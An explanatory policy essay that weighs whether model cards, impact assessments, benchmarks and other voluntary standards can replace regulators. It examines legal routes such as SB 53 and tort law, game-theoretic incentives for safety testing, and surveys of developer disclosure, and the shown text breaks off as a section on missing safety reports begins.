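# Can technical standards such as model cards and impact assessments replace institutional oversight of AI?

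## What do model cards, impact assessments and standards do, and what does an oversight body do?

A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by a group, of how to build, test, document or manage something. Railway track gauges and the PDF file format are examples. In artificial intelligence (AI), the standards people argue about mostly concern which safety tests a developer should run before releasing a model, and what it should document and publish. Following them is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Researchers, companies and international bodies have written many since the late 2010s, and legislators in the European Union and several American states now refer to them in statutes.

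People disagree about whether such documents could replace a regulator. Some think good standards, adopted voluntarily and backed by ordinary law, can do most of a regulator's work. Others reply that somebody with authority still has to write the rules, interpret them, check compliance, punish breaches and revise the rules when the technology changes. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what these documents contain.

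### Model cards

A model card is a structured document that accompanies an AI model and records what the model is for, how its developer tested it, how it performed and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a record of one or two pages with nine sections. "Model details" covers who built the model, when, which version it is and whom to contact. "Intended use" lists the purposes the developer intended and those it ruled out. "Factors" lists whatever might change performance, such as the groups of people in the data, the type of camera or the lighting. "Metrics" explains why the developer chose its performance measures and decision thresholds. Two separate sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. "Quantitative analyses" gives the results for each factor and for combinations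 of factors, so that a reader can find the error rate for older women as well as for women and for older people. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats.

The useful part of a model card is the breakdown of results by group. In a sample card for a smile detector, the software was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave other groups that label. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this difference. Another sample card compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better.

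Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to fill in a model card's training-data section, since the data may be proprietary. They also wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that nobody was likely to formalise the format tightly enough in the near term to prevent misleading results. They wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) alongside model cards.

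Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now publish a longer safety report called a system card, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Major developers also publish safety frameworks, their own policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the effect of cards and frameworks depends on how complete and accessible the information is and whether anyone acts on it.

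A model card is also much less complete than a full technical file. The EU's AI Act calls for documentation of a system's design, data, testing, risk management and monitoring after sale, and Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) concluded in *TechOps* that neither model cards nor related templates cover all of it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, distinguish documentation from transparency because a firm can keep thorough internal records and still publish something that omits the relevant parts.

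### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a written study, made before or during use, of whom an AI system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. It covers a particular use of the system, so a hospital that uses the same language model to draft letters and to rank patients might need a quite different assessment for each.

The international reference text for AI impact assessments is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). ISO and the IEC are standards development organisations, whose participants write standards by consensus. Their guide has eleven steps. An organisation using the guide documents its procedure, fits it in with its other risk reviews, decides when to assess, sets the scope, assigns responsibilities, and fixes thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It then performs the assessment,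 analyses the results, records and reports them, obtains approval, and monitors what happens afterwards. The written assessment covers the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the places and languages in which it will run, the people it affects, its foreseeable benefits and harms (including harms from failure and misuse), and the measures planned in response.

ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. But this is only guidance, and ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 uses the word "should". Under the guide, an organisation that wants to assess only its "high-risk" systems should document what it counts as high-risk. Unless a law defines the term, a company could set the threshold just above its own product, skip the full assessment, and still have followed the guide.

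### Tests and pass marks

A complete safety-testing standard would specify what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts as a pass. Existing standards cover the first two much better than the third.

AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is an example of a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule). Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons and privacy. Testers prompt the chat model, record its replies, and use other AI models to judge which replies violate a written assessment standard. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test.

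The grade comes from comparing a model with a reference system, which combines the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. Suppose the reference gives violating replies to 2% of prompts. A model that does so for less than 1% of prompts is graded "Very Good", 1% to 3% "Good", 3% to 6% "Fair" and more than 6% "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, under 0.1%. An unchanged product can therefore drop a grade if the reference models improve. Purchasers may find the grades informative, but there is no rule on which grade a model needs before release, and MLCommons warns that "Good" does not mean free of risk. The benchmark also uses artificial prompts and single exchanges, so it misses harms that build up over a long conversation.

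Guidance on how to test AI stops even earlier. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its own best-practice document. That division of labour seems reasonable, since engineers can agree on how to test a system without having a view on which results are acceptable for a particular use, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

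Test standards of this sort govern how people measure a model. Documentation standards, such as the model card template and the reporting headings in ISO/IEC 42005, govern what people write down. Management standards govern the organisation. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. Because it contains requirements, an outside auditor can certify a company against it, and ITU lists another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of those auditors. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so two certified companies could still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

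Most writers on AI use the word "standard" more broadly than ISO/IEC, whose definition requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) adopts the ISO/IEC definition. Neither the model card template nor AILuminate would obviously qualify under it.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Legislators can write a standard into a statute, and Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares several ways American states have done so. Texas offers an affirmative defence (a ground for defeating a claim) to companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar recognised text. Montana requires those who deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk framework that takes external standards into account. A New York bill would let the state's Attorney General name further standards that qualify, but most of the other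 bills don't specify who decides which standards qualify.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, imposes legal duties on developers for documents they already published voluntarily. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card or model card with the required contents counts as that report. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

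A legislature can also remove a standard's legal role without any change to the standard itself, as Colorado did with NIST's framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the original act let companies using AI for consequential decisions show "reasonable care" through a risk programme consistent with that framework. The replacement law dropped the duty of care, along with the annual impact assessments, the risk programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

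Contracts can also require such documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, obliges federal agencies buying language models to request model, system or data cards from the vendor. Agencies should also make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a breach. The memorandum covers truthfulness and political neutrality, not dangerous capabilities, and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Private buyers can similarly demand certificates from suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI as it has elsewhere, because AI's customers are spread over so many sectors that few have enough leverage. In Europe, harmonised standards have their own formal legal effect.

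Courts may use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even where no statute or contract mentions it. Lawyers disagree about how much weight this evidence should carry. Fryc thinks that following widely adopted standards can be decisive in most AI cases under strict liability, where the injured person need not show carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. In the classic case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for lacking working radio receivers, although most of the trade also lacked them. Hurwitz and Lu's survey is probably the safer guide because it draws on actual rulings, though they acknowledge that their sample is fairly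 small. They expect judges to be especially wary of AI standards, which have arrived before the accidents and engineering experience that usually precede a standard.

### The five functions of an oversight body

An oversight body is an organisation with authority over developers. It may be public, like a medicines regulator, or private, if its members have really given it power over them. Its work comes down to five functions:

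- Setting: deciding what the rule demands, including any number in it.
- Interpreting: ruling on what the words cover in an unclear case, in a way that developers have to accept.
- Checking: finding out what happened by some means other than the developer's word, such as an inspection or a repeat of the test.
- Sanctioning: attaching a consequence to a breach, from a fine to an order to withdraw the product.
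- Revising: changing the rule when it turns out to be wrong or out of date.

One organisation does not have to hold all five. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, the legislature set the duties, the Office of Emergency Services reviews serious incident reports, and the Attorney General is responsible for penalties. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

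This invented clause shows where each function applies: "Test for dangerous cyber capability before release; do not release a high-capability model without adequate safeguards."

| Words in the clause | What the text settles | What it leaves open | Function needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test for dangerous cyber capability" | Some cyber test must take place | Which test, and who checks that the developer ran it properly | Setting, checking |
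| "before release" | The test comes first | Whether a limited preview or internal use is "release" | Interpreting |
| "high-capability" | There is a line | Who sets it, and where | Setting |
| "adequate safeguards" | Having none is a breach | Who judges adequacy | Interpreting |
| No words | Nothing | What follows a breach | Sanctioning |
| No words | Nothing | Who amends the clause | Revising |

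If a company runs no test at all, the text of the standard is enough to establish a breach. Companies that try to comply are harder to judge. Suppose a developer gives its model ten simulated break-ins and the model completes six. The developer counts seven or more as "high", so it releases the model. A competitor that set the line at five would have had to add safeguards to the same model. An outside tester then gives the model more time and better tools, and it completes eight. The developer's result was honest, but somebody still has to decide which result counts.

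Suppose the developer gives in and adds a filter that stops 97 of every 100 harmful requests. An attacker who can keep trying will soon get through, so a hospital's security staff might well call the filter inadequate while the developer calls it the best available. A year later, every new model completes all ten break-ins, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

Better drafting would close some of these gaps. The clause could name the test and set "high" at five break-ins out of ten, though it would then go out of date sooner. SB 53 deals with "release" by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for evaluation. It leaves the harder words to large developers, which define their own capability thresholds and review whether their own mitigations are adequate. The statute doesn't ban release either, but it requires a large developer to follow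 its published safety framework, so one that put the invented clause in its framework would have to comply with it. The developer could also rewrite the clause, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

Some of the disagreement over whether standards can substitute for oversight arises because "substitute" has more than one sense. Full substitution, the strongest sense, would mean that standards and the organisations that write them perform all five functions with no other authority behind them. A standards organisation can set and revise rules and publish interpretations, but it would need powers granted by somebody else to inspect an unwilling company or fine it.

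Partial substitution is a more modest idea, in which standards take over some of the functions, mainly setting and part of checking, while courts, contracts and general law cover the rest. The Texas defence fits this pattern, as do the injury cases that Hurwitz and Lu studied. Partial substitution works only if the other institutions do their share, and do it in time. A court hearing an injury claim, for example, rules on what was "adequate" only after someone has been hurt.

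Interim substitution means using standards until a regulator exists. A standard with large gaps can still be worth adopting for this purpose, since it gives developers practice in testing and gives the future regulator definitions that people have already tried out. The risk is that the standard delays the creation of a regulator, so what matters is whether a regulator later takes the standard over or legislators treat it as a reason not to create one.

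## Why might standards be enough?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fullest case for relying on standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they propose that private bodies write the detailed rules for AI through an open process and that companies adopt them voluntarily, with the government playing a secondary role. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view, advising Congress to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses that advice in its commentary *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

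Mueller and Yoo don't think the existing documents are good enough. They write that model cards vary widely between companies and often lack the detail an outsider would need, and that NIST's framework is at most a first step. Their claim is about who should write the rest. They argue that if no standards body spells out what careful AI development involves, a legislature or a regulator will, or judges will work it out through a series of injury cases.

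### Comparing real institutions

An ideal system for governing AI would be democratic, expert, quick to change, specific enough to follow and cheap to enforce. Mueller and Yoo think no institution could be all of these, because the qualities conflict. Public consultation takes time. A detailed rule is easier to follow than a vague one but goes out of date sooner, and the people who know most about AI often have a financial stake in it. So they use a "second-best" method, comparing institutions as they actually exist. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" fallacy for rejecting an institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

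Whether a voluntary standard or a regulator prevents more unsafe releases can depend on how long the regulator takes to set up. Suppose developers would release ten unsafe models a year if nobody stopped them. The standard is available at once and prevents four of the ten. The regulator would prevent six but needs four years to start work. Over ten years the standard prevents 40 unsafe releases, which is fewer than half but still more than the regulator's 36. If the regulator needs only three years, it prevents 42. Mueller and Yoo rank the two by general argument and historical cases rather than by estimating such quantities, so their ranking depends heavily on how closely those cases resemble AI.

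Mueller and Yoo are also stricter with governments than with standards bodies. They judge governments largely on their record. They admit that several of the standards bodies now working on AI need much improvement, including ISO/IEC, where independent experts cannot take part directly and the finished texts are behind a paywall, but they argue that better institutional design can fix this. Perhaps it can, but then it would be fair to compare a redesigned standards body with a redesigned regulator. They mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, and acknowledge that a complete analysis would cover other arrangements too.

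### Letting standards compete

The first of the comparison's four dimensions is what Mueller and Yoo call governance architecture, meaning whether rules come from the top or emerge from below. A government rule binds everyone, so its mistakes affect everyone until the government corrects them, but companies can decline to adopt a bad voluntary standard.

Their example of a government mistake is the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware that the US government tried to establish as a standard in the 1990s and that would have let law enforcement read encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher published major security flaws in 1994, and the government gave up within a few years. This shows that officials can back a bad design, but it is weaker evidence against binding rules, because buyers were free to ignore the chip. If anything, it shows that voluntary adoption can limit the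 damage from a mistake.

It is hard to predict which technical standard will win. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Bluetooth came to be used for headsets and keyboards instead. A regulator that had chosen early might well have chosen wrongly. But buyers could judge these standards for themselves, because they were the ones who had to put up with a slow connection. Someone choosing between two chatbots can't easily tell which one would give a terrorist better help, and probably wouldn't be the victim of an attack.

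Standards bodies also compete with each other. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was trying to standardise it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes internet protocols. Frustrated by the slow pace and what he called "endless philosophical rat holes", he left with several browser developers and founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which went on to standardise the web successfully. Mueller and Yoo compare this to Charles Tiebout's economic theory that towns provide better services because residents can move away. The W3C case supports the idea that the freedom to leave keeps standards bodies responsive. But a company could also leave because the rules are too strict, so this freedom could weaken standards as well as improve them.

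Competition also lets different industries set different standards. Makers of medical AI and self-driving cars need different tests, and under private standards each group can develop its own without waiting for a regulator's decision. The usual reply is that a government can also be flexible, by setting a target and letting companies choose how to meet it. Mueller and Yoo think this works for air pollution, where a regulator can measure emissions, but much less well for AI, whose risks can rarely be captured in one number. A vague legal duty without such a number is hardest on small firms, which can't afford specialists to interpret it. That is a good argument for detailed specifications, though a public agency could also publish them.

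### Expertise, speed and reach

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier AI. Mueller and Yoo cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for new PhDs, and add that a handful of generalists couldn't cover every use of AI. Developers see failures first and learn which safeguards work in practice. They are also more likely to take a standard seriously if they helped to write it. Their knowledge also makes it easier for them to shape the standard to favour themselves, though Mueller and Yoo point out that companies lobby regulators too.

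On adaptability, the best example for supporters of standards is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters spent over a year on a text that assumed each AI system would have a particular use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. The final law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 10²⁶. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation, and commentators concluded that California's threshold would already have been obsolete.

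A private body could presumably change such a number faster than a legislature could. Mueller and Yoo concede, however, that standards bodies recreate many of the same delays to keep their legitimacy, and that a body can also move too early. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, ISO promoted a network architecture it had planned in advance with the backing of many governments. The architecture proved too complicated, and the IETF won with protocols that engineers had already tried out in working software. This counts against writing standards ahead of practice, whoever writes them, and ISO is again among the early movers in AI. The episode also gives some support to the judges whom Hurwitz and Lu expect to distrust early AI standards.

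The last dimension is scale. Laws generally apply only within one country, while a company anywhere can adopt a private standard and build one product for many markets. Mueller and Yoo note that AI depends less on global uniformity than the internet does, because a chatbot in Brazil works even if chatbots in Japan follow other rules. They also accept that a treaty would arguably harmonise rules better than private standards, which fail wherever national laws conflict with them. But they argue that governments seldom agree on such treaties. World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce, for instance, collapsed in 2023 after long disagreement among the major economies. Governments also interfere in private standards bodies, but Mueller and Yoo think this does less damage than putting governments formally in charge.

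### Two games

Most of these successes involve technologies that have to connect to each other. A company that ignored the Wi-Fi standard would sell laptops that couldn't get online. Two simple games show why a safety standard might not work the same way. In each, two firms choose at the same time, and the table gives Firm A's payoff first and Firm B's second.

In the interoperability game, the firms choose between two technical formats.

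| | Firm B uses format X | Firm B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither firm cares which format they use as long as they match. If each picks at random, they match half the time and each earns 1.5 on average. A standards body can raise this to 3 just by announcing "use X". Nobody needs to enforce the announcement, because a firm that switched to Y on its own would drop from 3 to 0.

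In the safety-testing game, each firm decides whether to run expensive tests before releasing a model. A firm that skips them gets to market first.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B tests, Firm A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If Firm B skips, Firm A earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. The same is true of Firm B, so each firm gains a point by skipping, whatever the other does. Both skip and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Publishing a testing standard changes none of these numbers. The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. If a model harms outsiders and the firms never pay for it, they may not even want both to test.

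Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that while compatibility standards carry strong incentives for adoption, other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs without an immediate benefit. AI needs both kinds. A common format for reporting flaws to a developer resembles the first kind, since everyone saves time by using the same one. A requirement to spend three months looking for dangerous capabilities is much closer to the second.

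The safety-testing game is more hopeful if the firms meet again and again. Suppose each firm tests until its rival skips, then stops for good, and a point in the next round is worth *d* points now, with *d* below 1. Testing forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). Skipping is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is worth at least as much as skipping whenever *d* is one third or more, which isn't a demanding condition for a company that expects to be around for years.

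A standard could help here by defining what counts as testing, and a published system card lets rivals see whether a firm has done it. But firms have to trust what the cards report and believe that later rounds will matter. A firm may not believe that if it expects the first company to reach some level of AI to win everything.

### What could make a company test anyway

Skipping testing earns a firm exactly one extra point in either case, so an expected loss of more than one point for skipping would make testing the better choice even if the firms met only once. Mueller and Yoo don't use this game, but all their answers to the problem that standards are voluntary are in effect ways to add such a loss.

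Mueller and Yoo put most weight on the threat of regulation. If private standards look too weak, the government may impose harsher rules, so companies have a reason to make their standards strong. They cite a study of corporate environmentalism by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) as empirical support, and they want officials to keep the threat credible by periodically reviewing whether to intervene.

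Recent events in Washington partly fit this account. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a government power to block the release of some unsafe ones. On 29 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended system access among the terms. Perhaps the companies signed because they feared a law. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the same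 day that the negotiations had stalled, so the threat of a law was weaker than it had been earlier in the month.

Another problem with this threat is that a new law would burden careful and careless firms alike. Suppose each firm would lose 10 points under the law, and one firm's skipping makes the law 5 percentage points more likely. That firm's expected loss is half a point, less than the one point it gains by skipping. It would still skip, and its rival would have the same expected loss without gaining anything.

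Existing law is better targeted because it applies to the firm that caused the harm. Employers, landlords and lenders that use AI to screen applicants still have to obey discrimination law. Someone injured by a carelessly built system can sue for negligence or over a defective product. Mueller and Yoo, like Hurwitz and Lu, expect compliance with a standard to help a company in such cases but not to decide them.

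Plaintiffs are already using this route, and developers can no longer assume that the courts will leave them alone. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company on 14 October 2026, as well as five private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI that month, over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health. Nobody has proved these accusations yet. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the chatbot company Character.AI settled, and courts refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

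Lawsuits work best when there is an identifiable victim and a company with enough money to pay. They work badly when a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or when a catastrophe would cost far more than the developer could pay. The White House's framework could limit liability further. It would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but would stop them from regulating AI development or penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the state might have no case against the developer, even if the developer had done little or no testing. That would depend on how Congress worded the ban. The framework promotes voluntary standards, but it could weaken the case for them if that case depends on liability.

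Agencies can also act against a company that claims to follow a standard and doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has a general power to act against deceptive business practices and has already brought cases against firms that misdescribed what their AI could do. This power can give a voluntary promise legal force once a company has made it. It doesn't apply to a company that promises nothing, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep any promise vague.

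Mueller and Yoo's remaining answer is reputation. The big developers might leave a standards body and write themselves a lax standard elsewhere, while the academics and civil society groups who stayed finish a strict one. Companies that chose the lax standard would then face a public backlash, which might lead to regulation. This is plausible, but Mueller and Yoo don't give an AI case in which it has happened, and it depends on the public noticing a difference between two long technical documents.

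Together, these pressures might well exceed one point for a famous company with a consumer product. Their main weakness is that a skipped test may go undetected. If a firm thinks there is a 5% chance that skipping a test will ever hurt it, the loss has to exceed 20 points, or twenty times what it gains by skipping, before testing is worthwhile. A good standard can raise that 5%, since it is easier to show that a firm skipped a named test than that it was careless in general, but someone still has to check.

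### Standards alongside law

Other supporters of standards give the law a larger role from the start. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that laws should define what counts as acceptable AI and that technical standards should specify how a company demonstrates that its AI meets that definition. They say standards should complement the law and leave existing regimes in place.

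They want to standardise a "risk manifest", a file that accompanies an AI system and that software can read. It records the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its energy use, its limitations and its scores on bias tests. Their sample manifest describes a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It includes a disparate impact ratio of 0.87 (a comparison of how often two groups get a favourable result, where 1 means equally often) and a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children. The manifest sets no minimum for the ratio, so the developer could send the same file to a country that required at least 0.8 and would accept the tool, and to one that required 0.9 and would reject it.

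Wasi and colleagues use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as their precedent. Companies met its general duties partly by following ISO 27001, an existing standard for information security. They think the combination worked because the law supplied the obligation and the fines while the standard supplied the procedures. They also warn against copying it too closely. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security, which is fairly stable, whereas a manifest has to describe how a model behaves, which can change with new prompts or data.

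Wasi and colleagues are more specific than Mueller and Yoo about how to check developers' claims. A digital signature proves that nobody altered a score after the developer signed it, but not that the test behind it was honest. Under their proposal, independent auditors or certified testing bodies would therefore rerun the evaluations on the same data, and a company could lose its certificate if the system later behaved differently in use. Without such checks, Wasi and colleagues expect "compliance theater". They hope that manifests will spread mainly through purchasing, as machine-readable lists of software components did after the US government began to require them from suppliers. That could work for a hospital tool with a few large buyers, but it would do less for a general chatbot because, as Roberts and Ziosi noted, few of its customers have much leverage.

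### What is left for the state

Mueller and Yoo clearly give private bodies two of the five functions of an oversight body, setting the rules and revising them. They leave sanctioning mostly to the state, through the courts and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, with some help from customers and public opinion. They say much less about who would interpret the rules and check that companies follow them. Courts would interpret a standard when somebody sues, and auditors could check companies against it, but Mueller and Yoo don't name anyone whose interpretation companies must accept between lawsuits, or anyone with the right to inspect a company that refuses.

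Their proposal would therefore replace only part of institutional oversight. The government would still have to enforce commitments, stop big firms from using standards to shut out competitors, and maintain the threat of regulation. Mueller and Yoo also suggest that it pay for poorer groups to take part. They take their general attitude from the judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote of the early internet, "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements." That is sound advice for the interoperability game, where firms will keep to any arrangement they reach.

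But Mueller and Yoo also give the government the job of addressing market failures, and the safety-testing game is a textbook market failure. Each firm does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, even before counting the harm to the public. So even under their own division of labour, the state can't leave safety testing to private arrangements unless the law and other pressures already make skipping tests against a company's interests.

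## Is what developers publish about their models complete and reliable?

Rivals, customers and courts can hold a company to a testing standard only if they can find out which tests it ran, and they mostly depend on the company to publish that information. Researchers know fairly well what companies' published documents leave out, because anyone can read them and count the gaps, but it is much harder to check whether the contents are true.

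### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of model cards. It covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as it stood on 1 October 2022. The site encouraged model cards, and 32,111 of its 74,970 models (43%) had one. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card had few users.

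Liang and colleagues then used a keyword search to find out which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues automatically sorted the sentences by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The sorting may have missed some results, so the true share may be higher. The reported results tended to be overall scores, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had designed the format to show.

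Most of the sections were also becoming rarer, except those on training and environmental impact. The environmental sections were probably an exception because model-building tools had automatically written 542 of the 639. Developers may be more willing to document something if it takes them no effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card makes people use a model more. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models that got no new card. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads did not change significantly in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose about as much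 as in the comparison group (2.2% against 2.4%).

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26, but they posted the other batch only a week later, so its three-week period must have included Thanksgiving too. At best, then, a good card attracts some users, which gives developers a reason to write one, as supporters of voluntary standards would hope. But downloads don't show whether anyone used the models more safely.

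### How much the large developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

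The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14. Still, some of the decline seems to reflect less openness. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, whereas Google lost only six points under the same new criteria.

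The results on testing matter most for safety standards:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which risks it considered | 9 |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
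| How far its training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference in how companies report capabilities and risks to the companies' incentives. A high capability score helps to sell a model, while a published risk could help somebody sue. Mueller and Yoo rely partly on lawsuits to make companies test, but if Wan and colleagues are right, lawsuits might make companies test more and publish less.

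Business customers seem to push companies to disclose more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. But this pressure isn't reliable, since Amazon belongs to the same group and scored 39.

Companies also disclose unevenly on commitments they have made to the government. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from safety testing to watermarking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 items and looked for public evidence available by December 2024 that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their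 models could do, but 11 scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

A zero in this study means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company could have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. Some, such as a promise to "advance privacy", were so vague that it was hard to say what would count as keeping them. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their judgments. The study is therefore a better guide to what outsiders can confirm than to what the companies did.

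Scores of this kind also depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, checked the documentation of 39 models against 21 criteria from the EU's AI Act. Scores ranged from 43% to 90%, with an average of 64%. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models scored 74%, while Meta scored 31 out of 100 in the transparency index. The two assessments covered different models and asked different questions, but Meta could truthfully advertise either score. Knowing the criteria in advance probably helps, since the developers of the top-scoring model, the Swiss Apertus 70B, had the AI Act in mind from the start.

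### Late and missing safety reports

These surveys give a company some credit for a thin report. Several frontier models have come out with no report at all.

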